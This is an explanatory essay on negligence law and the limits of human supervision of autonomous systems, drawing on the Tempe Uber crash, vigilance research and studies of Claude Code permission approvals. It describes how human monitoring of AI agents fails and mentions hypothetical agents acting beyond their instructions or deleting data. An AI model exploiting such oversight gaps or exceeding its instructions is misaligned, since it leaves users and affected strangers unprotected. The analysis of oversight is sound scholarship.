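# The user's duty to test and monitor autonomous systems, and why it shrinks as autonomy grows

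## What does the law ask of someone who uses an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, trading algorithms, and AI agents that send emails, write code and make payments for people. Anyone who uses such a system ordinarily owes other people reasonable care, and much of that care consists of testing the system before relying on it and monitoring it afterwards. Lawyers disagree about how this duty changes as the system becomes more autonomous. Some think it shrinks, because it makes little sense to require a person to supervise a machine they can no longer follow or control, and they worry that people injured by the machine will then go uncompensated. The dispute is mostly about tort law, the part of private law that governs who pays when one person harms another,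 whether or not they have a contract.

### A crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber, the ride-hailing company, was developing the software and had put an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Vasquez was looking down in the seconds before the crash, and federal investigators later concluded that her phone had distracted her.

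She was alone in the car. Uber had decided in 2017 to cut its safety drivers to one per vehicle, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. Richard Wallace of the Center for Automotive Research said there that more demanding tests commonly used two or three people, that one was clearly cheaper, and that the work was dull most of the time. Safety drivers often sat alone for up to eight hours while the computer steered.

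If Herzberg's family had taken a negligence claim to trial in a common-law country such as the United States or England, they would have had to prove four things: a duty to act with care, a breach of that duty, actual harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm (Botero Arcila, *AI Liability in Europe*, 2023). Lawyers in continental Europe usually count three, because they treat duty and breach together as fault.

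Duty and damage are easy to establish here. American courts ordinarily find a duty of care wherever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and sending an unfinished self-driving car down a public street does that. Breach means conduct below the standard of care, the level of precaution that the law requires. The handbook *Autonomes Fahren* explains that lawyers traditionally measure breach against a hypothetical "reasonable man". A person whose whole job is to watch the road falls below that standard by looking at a phone instead. Whether Uber itself fell below it is harder to decide, because the answer depends on what the company should have done about the foreseeable chance that a lone, bored employee would stop looking.

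The claim could still fail on causation, because the family would have to show that an attentive operator would have braked or swerved in time. If no human could have reacted fast enough, Vasquez's inattention did not cause the death, and she would not be liable for it. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no court ruled on these questions in their case.

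### How much care is enough?

Judge Learned Hand gave a famous answer in 1947, in an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been minding it was ashore. His test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution in money, time and lost usefulness. P is the probability of the harm without the precaution, and L is the size of the loss if the harm occurs. Omitting the precaution is negligent when B is less than P times L. The JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, applies the same formula to human oversight of AI. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a careful calculation counts only the part of P the precaution removes.

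Suppose, using invented figures, that a second safety driver costs $300 a shift, a fatal crash means a loss of $10 million, and a car with one driver has a 3 in 50,000 chance of such a crash on any shift. If the second driver cuts that chance to 1 in 50,000, the precaution saves an average of 2/50,000 × $10 million, or $400 a shift. Because that is more than $300, a firm that goes without the second driver is negligent. Now suppose the second driver also gets bored and cuts the chance only to 2 in 50,000. The saving falls to $200, so the firm may leave the seat empty. The firm then owes other people on the road less care than in the first case, even though they face a higher risk.

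Courts seldom have figures like these, and many never state the formula. European fault law applies a similar test. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) bases a firm's duties of care on which measures are "possible" and which are "reasonable". The Hand formula is one way to decide whether a measure is reasonable, and it is needed only if the measure is possible.

### Users, producers and strangers

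The *user* is the person or firm that puts the system to work, such as a driver, a hospital or a company running an AI agent. The *producer* develops or sells it. The *injured party* suffers the harm and is often a stranger to both, as Herzberg was. The EU's AI Act calls the user a "deployer" and the producer a "provider". It uses "operator" for nearly everyone in the supply chain, while writers on liability usually use the word to mean the user. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal on AI liability distinguished two kinds of operator. The front-end operator, normally the user, controls the running of the system and benefits from it. The back-end operator, normally the producer, supplies updates and similar services.

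Unusually, Uber was both user and producer. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program cannot rewrite it, and the program's maker is not there when it makes a mistake. The two can agree in their contract who pays for mistakes, but a stranger harmed by the program has no contract to rely on. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm from AI. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the taskforce treats negligence as the main route to liability where there is no contract, and thinks a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

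### The duties inside "reasonable care"

Reasonable care covers several obligations, which arise at different times, and a user can breach one without breaching the others. One is to choose a system that suits the task and the staff who will work with it. A firm that uses a lane-keeping system built for motorways in a city centre has breached this obligation before anything malfunctions.

The next duty is to test the system, before use and again after changes. One round of testing may not be enough, as a dispute described in Beckers and Teubner's *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023) suggests. A trading computer called K1 searched online sources to gauge the mood of investors and predict US stock futures. The first simulations looked highly promising, but in live trading K1 regularly lost large sums, including more than $20 million on a single day in February 2018. The investor,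 a Hong Kong tycoon, sued the broker for $23 million.

Monitoring means checking the system while it works, whether by watching the road or a screen, reading logs, sampling outputs or setting alarms. Maintenance means keeping the system fit for use by cleaning its sensors and updating its software. Stepping in should be considered separately from monitoring, because a person may see an error but lack the time, the authority or a way to stop it.

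German scholars work with a similar list. The Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner holds that a firm can be at fault for a digital system's malfunction because of how it selected, maintained or monitored the system. Beckers and Teubner (2024) quote him with approval in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*. Rachum-Twaig (2020) would turn some of this into fixed rules for AI-based robots, including a monitoring duty, built-in emergency brakes, and continuing support and patches. Anyone who failed to meet the rules would be liable, and ordinary tort law would apply if the rules were met. Usually only the producer can supply a brake or a patch, so the user's part is to buy a system that has the brake and to install the patch when it arrives.

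In Tempe, Vasquez failed to monitor the car and so failed to step in. Uber chose how to organise that monitoring when it decided to send out one driver. Whether the software was ready for a public road at night was a matter for testing, and Vasquez could not have settled it by paying closer attention.

### Other routes to compensation

Negligence is only one ground on which a court can order someone to pay. Werro and Büyüksagis explain in *The bounds between negligence and strict liability* that negligence rests on a lack of due care, whereas strict liability is based on the risk of an activity or a thing and applies however carefully the defendant behaved. In Germany, as Beckers and Teubner point out, only the legislature may extend strict liability to new dangers. Strict liability there already covers motor vehicles, including the software that drives them, but not autonomous software in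 general.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrongful act, as an employer is for an employee's. Uber could have been vicariously liable for Vasquez's lapse even if its own staffing and training had been faultless. But the rule applies only if the wrongdoer is a legal person, and under current law software is not one.

Product liability falls on the producer of a defective product. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) describes the three kinds of defect that American courts recognise: an item that departs from its blueprint, a design that is not reasonably safe, and a failure to warn. The producer is strictly liable for an item that departs from its blueprint, but one common test of a design is whether a reasonable alternative existed, which requires weighing costs and benefits. A sound design that errs once in a million trips may therefore not be defective.

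The 2019 report of the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies has separate sections on the operator's strict liability, the producer's strict liability, fault and duties of care, and vicarious liability for autonomous systems. Because these grounds are separate, an injured party may still recover damages when the user's duty of care has shrunk to almost nothing, provided one of the other grounds applies.

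### Degrees of autonomy

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades the automation of driving from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout and corrects errors |
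| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and brings itself to a safe stop if necessary | Nothing while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

The most important step for the monitoring duty is from level 2 to level 3, where the task of watching the road passes from the human to the car. The levels are engineering categories and do not determine who is legally liable. They also describe what a finished system can do. Uber was working towards a car that needed no driver, but until the software was proven, its safety driver had to watch the road as closely as anyone in a level 2 car.

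Software has no scale of autonomy with the same standing, but a rough one is easy to draw. At the lowest level, a program makes suggestions, as when a hospital system proposes a diagnosis and a doctor decides. At the middle level, it acts on approval, as when an agent prepares a payment and waits for someone to click. At the highest level, it acts unsupervised and pays the invoices overnight. The law firm Freshfields, in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), describes companies moving along such a spectrum, from AI that assists decisions towards systems that decide and act under human oversight. Software can often wait for approval, so its user has a chance to check each action before it takes effect. Driving has no good counterpart to this middle level, because a car at speed cannot wait.

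The think tank interface has proposed a finer five-level scale for AI agents and tied liability to it. At levels 1 and 2, where the agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to developers and the firms that integrate the agent into other products. At level 5, developers and providers bear more of it because the user has less control. The proposal draws on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which shields the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car from criminal liability for how the car drives itself. Because the proposal is a recommendation, it is not evidence that courts already allocate liability this way for software.

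### The thesis that duties shrink

Such proposals start from a limit on negligence. Selbst observes that no theory of negligence, whether it aims at fairness or at preventing accidents, makes a person liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. The more a system decides for itself, the less its user can foresee its errors, notice them in time (people are bad at staying alert through long, uneventful periods) or correct them. The law cannot reasonably demand a precaution that does not work. So the standard of care falls as autonomy rises, until the user need only buy a reputable system and keep it up to date. Even a system like this will sometimes hurt someone, and the injured person can prove that it caused the damage and still lose, because the user did not breach the duty of care.

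Much of the worry about the end of that chain comes from Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist. His *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2018) identified an "autonomy risk" in the stand-alone decisions of software agents. The English summary, *Digital Personhood*, proposes treating the machine's own misbehaviour as a breach of duty for which the company behind it must answer. There would be little need for this if the company's own conduct always amounted to a breach. Teubner and Anna Beckers, a private law scholar at Maastricht, developed the idea into a book, *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). According to García-Micó's review, the danger they have in mind when an algorithm works as a person's assistant is that it makes a decision beyond that person's instructions. Beckers and Teubner argue that current law leaves the victims to bear the loss when the humans involved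 have met their duties.

That claim concerns careful users and does not depend on their duties getting lighter. Beckers and Teubner hold that the gap would remain even if courts extended or overstretched the duties of care, because a system can cause harm after everyone has complied. The idea that the duties themselves shrink comes from other sources. In 2021, Wagner reported a widely shared view that users' control and responsibility diminish with autonomy while those of producers grow. Buiten (2022) likewise finds that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems shift control from users to producers. The law firm Ashurst, summarising the UK taskforce's draft statement, lists among the difficulties for liability that human intervention decreases as autonomy increases.

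The evidence that users lose control as autonomy grows is stronger than the evidence that their legal duty shrinks. Inferring a loss of duty from a loss of control requires a legal argument, and Selbst's work gives reasons to examine that argument closely. He mainly studies the least autonomous software tools, which only advise. He argues that even their errors "cease being the fault of the operator", because the tools look for patterns humans cannot recognize and the user often cannot tell a mistake from a success. If he is right, a user's liability can shrink even while a human makes every decision, and opacity causes part of the effect that the thesis attributes to autonomy.

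The other reason is that a user who cannot supervise a machine still controls whether to switch it on, for which tasks and after how much testing. When monitoring stops working, the Hand formula doesn't support more of it, but it may well support a longer trial or a narrower task, since those precautions now prevent more of the remaining harm. On that view, the user's duties would apply earlier instead of shrinking. Selbst objects to letting professionals shed their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer" and leaving the manufacturer to pay.

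## Why can people not keep watch over a system that works on its own?

A duty to monitor protects other people only if monitoring would prevent harm. When a system is nearly always right, a human watching it may prevent very little. The watcher's attention fades, and when something goes wrong there may be too little time to react. Often the watcher cannot tell a bad output from a good one, and a busy system produces more than anyone can read. A remedy for one of these limits may not help with another. For example, a louder alarm can rouse a bored driver but won't help a doctor who cannot see the tumour.

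### Attention

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mackworth studied their working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory.

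Mackworth's apparatus was a plain white surface on which a 6-inch pointer moved in a circle, one step a second. About a dozen times in 20 or 30 minutes, the pointer skipped a step, and the volunteer had to report it. Nothing else happened. According to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, some volunteers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour rest.

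*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A half-hour rest removed it completely. Performance also rose sharply when volunteers received a telephone message an hour into the watch encouraging them to try harder. But briefing people beforehand to be especially alert during one part of the watch had no effect. An interruption seems to help where a standing instruction to be careful does not.

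Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines. Since the early 1960s many of them have used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell a signal from background from how willing the person is to report one. The measure of the first is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real signals the watcher reports, F is the share of non-signals the watcher reports by mistake, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher first reports 85% of real signals and 1% of non-signals, and later reports 75% and 0.4%. Detection has fallen, but d′ has hardly changed, from 3.36 to 3.33. The watcher can still see the signals but has become more reluctant to report them, perhaps because so few appear.

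Many experiments show this pattern, though others find a real loss of sensitivity, especially when events come quickly. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, discuss a third possibility, which researchers had already raised in 1963: people stop attending to the display and look away, daydream or fall asleep. Feedback may correct excessive caution and rest may restore sensitivity, but a driver who has turned to a phone, as Uber's safety driver did in Tempe, needs something to bring their eyes back to the road.

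People can still detect signals after half an hour of monitoring. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that for stationary signals, the decline in detection was small and essentially complete within about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger declines with moving signals partly to tired eyes, and he thought most of the experiments were poorly controlled. Some experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals from the beginning.

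In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on the control of industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. The operator also loses skill through lack of practice. Because the machine hands over only when conditions are unusual, the person who takes over needs more skill than an ordinary operator.

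Besides getting bored, people come to trust a machine that is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (2010). They define complacency as checking an automated process too little, and they found that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which leads people to miss problems the machine has not flagged and to act on wrong advice. They found both tendencies in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

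The lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives an example from aviation in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. According to Htin, the automatic throttle on Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 malfunctioned in 2021, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover from the dive.

People may even follow a machine they have just seen fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in "Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios" (2016). A robot guided volunteers through a building, performing badly for half of them. Minutes later the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 volunteers followed it. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come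 in. Htin combines the two experiments, describing a single study in which every participant headed for a blocked exit. A staged fire with 26 people is weak evidence about hospital staff or drivers, and some of the volunteers may have guessed that a university would not let them come to harm.

A much larger test from 2026 used Claude Code, a current AI programming agent made by Anthropic that can ask its user for permission before taking an action. In the experiment, described in the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the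 command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. The drop from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, but the 17% is more troubling. Most testers let the command through even early on, before a long run of requests could have tired them, so habit and trust in the agent probably explain more of the failures than fatigue does. If so, shorter shifts would prevent only a small share of the failures.

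### Speed

An attentive person still needs time to understand a situation and act. In "Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles" (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles an hour, or about 31 metres a second, and asked them at intervals to take back control. None of the requests involved an emergency. On some drives the participants only watched, and on others they read a magazine.

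| Driver | Approximate time to take control | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest, watching the road | 2 seconds | 60 metres |
| Typical, watching the road | 4.5 seconds | 140 metres |
| Typical, reading | 6 seconds | 190 metres |
| Slowest overall | 26 seconds | 800 metres |

The spread in drivers' response times matters more than the average. Ten seconds' warning is ample for a typical driver but far too short for the slowest. The car travels a little over 300 metres in that time.

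Bo Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies in "Determinants of take-over time from automated driving" (2019) and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the warning was a sound or a vibration instead of only a light. Drivers holding a phone or another device took longer. Regaining steady control takes longer than taking hold of the wheel. In a simulator experiment that Natasha Merat and colleagues published in 2014, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over, enough time to travel more than a kilometre at 70 miles an hour.

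All these figures except the slowest apply to a driver who responds promptly to a warning. A level 2 car may give no warning, because the driver is responsible for noticing the error. The time taken to notice it is then added to the reaction time, and the vigilance research gives little reason to expect drivers to notice quickly.

Software acts faster than a car, but people can correct many of its mistakes later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. If it is right, someone who discovers a mistake an hour later can usually still undo it. But 0.8% of a sample that size is about 8,000 actions,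 and a person has to check those before the agent takes them.

### Knowledge

Even a person who watches carefully and has plenty of time may be unable to judge what they see, and this is most likely where the system is most useful. Htin describes a hospital that buys a program to detect tumours from image patterns too subtle for human vision. If a doctor could see those patterns, the hospital would have had little reason to buy the program.

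A doctor's review adds little in that case. Suppose the program flags 40 scans in which the doctor sees nothing wrong, and 10 of those patients have a tumour. If she overrules the program whenever she sees nothing, she misses all 10, and the hospital has wasted its money on the program. If she always defers to it, 30 healthy patients go on to unnecessary tests. To do better, she would have to tell the 10 from the 30, and she cannot do that by looking at the scans again. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in 1983, writing that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the human who monitors it has "an impossible task".

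As Tschider (2024) points out in *Humans Outside the Loop*, people who supervise AI also usually don't know the range of decisions it can make or how it can malfunction. A doctor knows roughly what mistakes a tired colleague will make, but she has no comparable experience with a program that may be excellent on one make of scanner and poor on another.

Htin would require the system to show its uncertainty and mark the data it relied on most. A warning that a scan differs from anything in the program's training data would help the doctor know when to distrust the result. Highlighting part of an image is less helpful if the doctor sees nothing there.

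This limit has an exception when work is hard to do but easy to check, because a user can then verify an output they could never have produced. For example, anyone can run a sorting program and see whether it sorts a list correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise for this reason, and that checking an agent's work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing it. The doctor can also test an output with a biopsy, but biopsies are slow and invasive, so she cannot order one for every scan.

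Even in software, people do not always use the tests they have. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 38% relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code, while 56% inspected the changes by eye.

### Volume

The amount of work an agent can finish alone has grown quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

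METR's hours measure how long the task would take a person, not how long the system runs. In Anthropic's data from around the start of 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Anthropic explains that the two figures can't be compared directly, because METR's measures human working time and comes from a test where nobody interrupts. METR's figure is more worrying for a supervisor, because it indicates how much work there is to check. If reviewing a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, a 27-hour task needs nearly three hours of review. If review time grew in step with the time horizon, it would increase about tenfold in a year.

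Users have already stopped trying to read everything their agents produce. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Code review also misses actions an agent takes along the way that leave no trace in the finished code, such as deleting files or reading passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

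Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, but it does suggest that users expect to find little wrong with the next one. They may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Another Anthropic analysis found that they use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. A plan is a single document about a decision the user cares about, whereas a permission request is often one of a hundred technical commands.

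### Do experienced users watch less?

Anthropic compared new users of Claude Code with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

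The conclusion is plausible, although part of the rise may come from experienced users attempting harder tasks. The reasons people interrupt are more informative. In Anthropic's data, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a bad approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

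So experienced users do watch differently, and they mainly check whether they are getting the work they wanted. This protects the user, but it protects other people only when a mistake that would hurt them also spoils the user's work. An agent can complete a task well and still expose a customer's private data.

Developers in the survey who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. People working on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey gives little reason to expect that warning people will make them supervise carefully,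 though its findings are correlations in what a few hundred volunteers reported about themselves. Heavy users may simply hear of more incidents, but the link between awareness and less review held after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex. Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the longest and hardest tasks receive the least supervision per step.

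### Can better design keep people watching?

Much of this evidence comes from badly designed supervision, such as having one person watch a clock for two hours or interrupting a programmer a hundred times with requests that are nearly always harmless. Engineers and psychologists have tested several improvements.

Short breaks work well against the vigilance decrement. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Such breaks take up roughly a tenth of the watch, during which somebody else has to cover or the system has to stop. An agent can be paused for 30 seconds, but a car on a motorway needs a second driver.

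Cameras that watch the driver have produced the largest measured effects. In "The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue" (2017), Michael Fitzharris and colleagues studied commercial drivers whose cabs had a camera that detected signs of drowsiness. A warning in the cab cut fatigue events by 66% compared with no feedback, and adding direct, real-time feedback from outside the cab raised the reduction to 95%. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the camera system. The drivers were also steering, which gave them more to do than a person supervising a self-driving car. And a camera can show only that the driver's eyes are open and pointing at the road, not whether the driver has understood what is there.

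Alerts let people respond only when something looks wrong instead of watching constantly. But when dangerous actions are rare, even an alarm that seems accurate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and an alarm catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also goes off for 1% of the rest. It will produce 90 real alerts and 999 false ones, so a person has to dismiss about eleven false alarms for every real one. Network security analysts already sift through large numbers of alerts, most of them false, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* compares their job to searching for a needle in a haystack. People who have learned that alerts are usually false will tend to dismiss the next one.

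Sampling deals with volume by having a person examine a random share of the work properly. If a reviewer checks a share s of an agent's actions and the agent makes the same mistake n times, the chance that at least one instance falls in the sample is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a reviewer checks a random 5% of an agent's actions and recognises every mistake in the sample, the chance of catching a mistake that the agent repeats 50 times is 92%. If the reviewer recognises only one mistake in five, the chance drops to about 40%. For a mistake that happens once, it can never exceed 5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent regularly sends customers the wrong price, but a very poor way to stop it from deleting a database. Sampling also requires the user to keep records, which most developers in the survey did not do.

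People also check better when they have something definite to look at. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the most sensitive kinds of action. The high rejection rate for plans fits this too, although users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. A firm could ask its staff to approve only the plan and any irreversible actions, which would leave them perhaps five requests a day instead of a hundred. It is unknown whether they would then catch more of the dangerous commands, since the experiment with the 1,053 testers did not try this arrangement.

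None of these measures gives a person knowledge they lack, and only some give them more time. Developers seem to want more than supervision. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant an agent more autonomy, more than half of the answers involved limits on what it could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions. For example, an agent without access to the customer database cannot delete it, even if no one is watching.

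## Why does the duty to test and monitor shrink as autonomy grows?

The limits on human supervision matter in law because courts have to decide how much supervision to expect. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz argue in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2022) that a user who can reasonably expect a device to act fully autonomously has no duty to monitor it, only to operate and maintain it properly.

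Four arguments support a smaller duty as autonomy grows. First, reviewing a reliable system's work can be a greater burden than the harm it prevents. Second, the law does not require people to do the impossible. Third, nobody can foresee a particular failure. Fourth, once a system has proved reliable, depending on it becomes reasonable or even customary. A court could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

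### Review can cost more than it saves

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm uses software to carry out tasks for its customers. Each failure causes $50,000 of harm to someone outside the firm, and having a person review a task costs $6. An early version of the software fails once in 1,000 tasks, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the failures. A later version fails once in 20,000 tasks, but its reviewer sees so few failures that their attention slips, and they catch only 40%.

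| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected harm per task without review | $50 | $2.50 |
| Share of failures the reviewer catches | 80% | 40% |
| Harm that review prevents, per task | $40 | $1 |
| Cost of review, per task | $6 | $6 |
| Does the Hand formula require review? | Yes | No |

Most of the change comes from the software's reliability. Even a reviewer as alert as before would prevent only $2 of harm per task with the later version, less than the $6 cost of review. The reviewer's attention determines whether review is worth its cost only when reliability is in a middle range. With a version that fails once in 5,000 tasks, an alert reviewer prevents $8 of harm per task and a bored one $4. The firm with the bored reviewer would then owe less care than the firm with the alert one, which would reward bad supervision. A court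 could avoid this by asking what a reviewer with proper breaks and tools would have caught.

Autonomy is not part of this calculation. Software that acts on its own and fails once in 1,000 tasks needs as much review as an advice-only tool with the same failure rate. Autonomy does have an indirect effect, because longer tasks take more work to review and faster actions leave less time to catch a mistake. But this argument mainly shows that the duty to review shrinks as reliability grows. Firms tend to give more freedom to systems that have worked well, so reliability and autonomy often, but not always, rise together.

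The smaller duty need not leave other people worse off. At 10,000 tasks a year, the early version harms about two people a year even with a careful reviewer, while the later version harms one person every two years with no reviewer. But total harm can rise again if the firm runs more tasks. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that a negligence rule may do little to stop people from carrying on an activity too much, because victims bear whatever harm remains after someone has taken the required care. A firm that has saved $6 a task can afford to run more tasks, and at 40,000 a year the later version also harms two people a year.

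The cost of review also includes the lost benefits of automation. Herbosch observes that a user could prevent any new harm, however bad the system, by independently verifying every output, but that this would "largely negate its economic benefits". This is a good reason not to check every output but a weaker reason to check none, because a user can review the riskiest tasks and keep most of the benefit.

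### The law does not demand the impossible

Htin describes a hospital where a program detects tumours that doctors cannot see. The main difficulty is that doctors cannot verify the result with their own senses, rather than cost, so Htin writes that the burden of precaution "effectively approaches infinity". No expected loss can exceed an infinite burden, so the Hand formula either stops working or, as some argue, excuses the hospital.

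The idea of an infinite burden is misleading, though. Looking at a scan for another ten minutes is a modest burden for a doctor, but she learns nothing from it, so the probability of harm stays the same. This excuses the hospital only from the second look, whereas an infinite burden would suggest that every precaution is too burdensome. The hospital could still try the program on old scans whose outcomes it knows, or order a biopsy for some of the patients the program flags. Those precautions have a finite burden and some effect, so the formula applies to them as usual. Htin himself proposes that courts define the burden as a set of processes they can verify.

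Selbst states the general principle that "negligence will never demand the impossible", but he describes cases where courts come close to demanding it. They measure everyone against the same reasonable person, so a clumsy defendant can be liable despite trying hard. They also hold people liable for momentary lapses of attention, although nobody can avoid every lapse. Legal theorists call these cases "pockets of strict liability". American common law traditionally went further with common carriers, such as railways, which owed their passengers the highest practicable degree of care. Selbst regards that rule as an outlier and partly a historical accident.

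The research shows that staying alert while watching a partly automated car is extremely hard, but not that it is impossible. Courts could therefore treat exceptional attention as a skill that anyone using such a car must have, or they could require only what an average driver can manage. Selbst considers both positions defensible. The stricter one would lead fewer people to use the technology, and the more lenient one would leave more injured people without compensation. He also warns that the law can tolerate pockets of strict liability because they are exceptions, and that machines that need constant watching may make them the rule.

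So the argument from impossibility is strongest when no human could have recognised the failure. It is much weaker when people could recognise the failure but usually don't, and weaker still when the software produces more work than the firm's staff can read. The firm can hardly use that as an excuse, because it decided how much work to give the software.

### Nobody can foresee a particular failure

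Negligence covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and writers on AI often describe the technology as unpredictable by design. Selbst separates several meanings of that claim. Depending on the legal issue, a court may ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, the specific risk or the person harmed. When a diagnostic program fails, a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, and any hospital could have foreseen both the kind of harm and who would suffer it.

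Selbst illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Nobody predicted one of its moves, which an expert took for a mistake, but it was still a move in a game of Go. If AlphaGo had made a bomb threat to clear the building, that would have been unpredictable in a different way. Legal writers often worry about failures of this second kind. The law professor Ryan Calo imagined a hybrid car designed to improve its own fuel efficiency. It runs its engine overnight in the garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the family. Selbst doubts that this is a realistic risk for a machine built only to drive.

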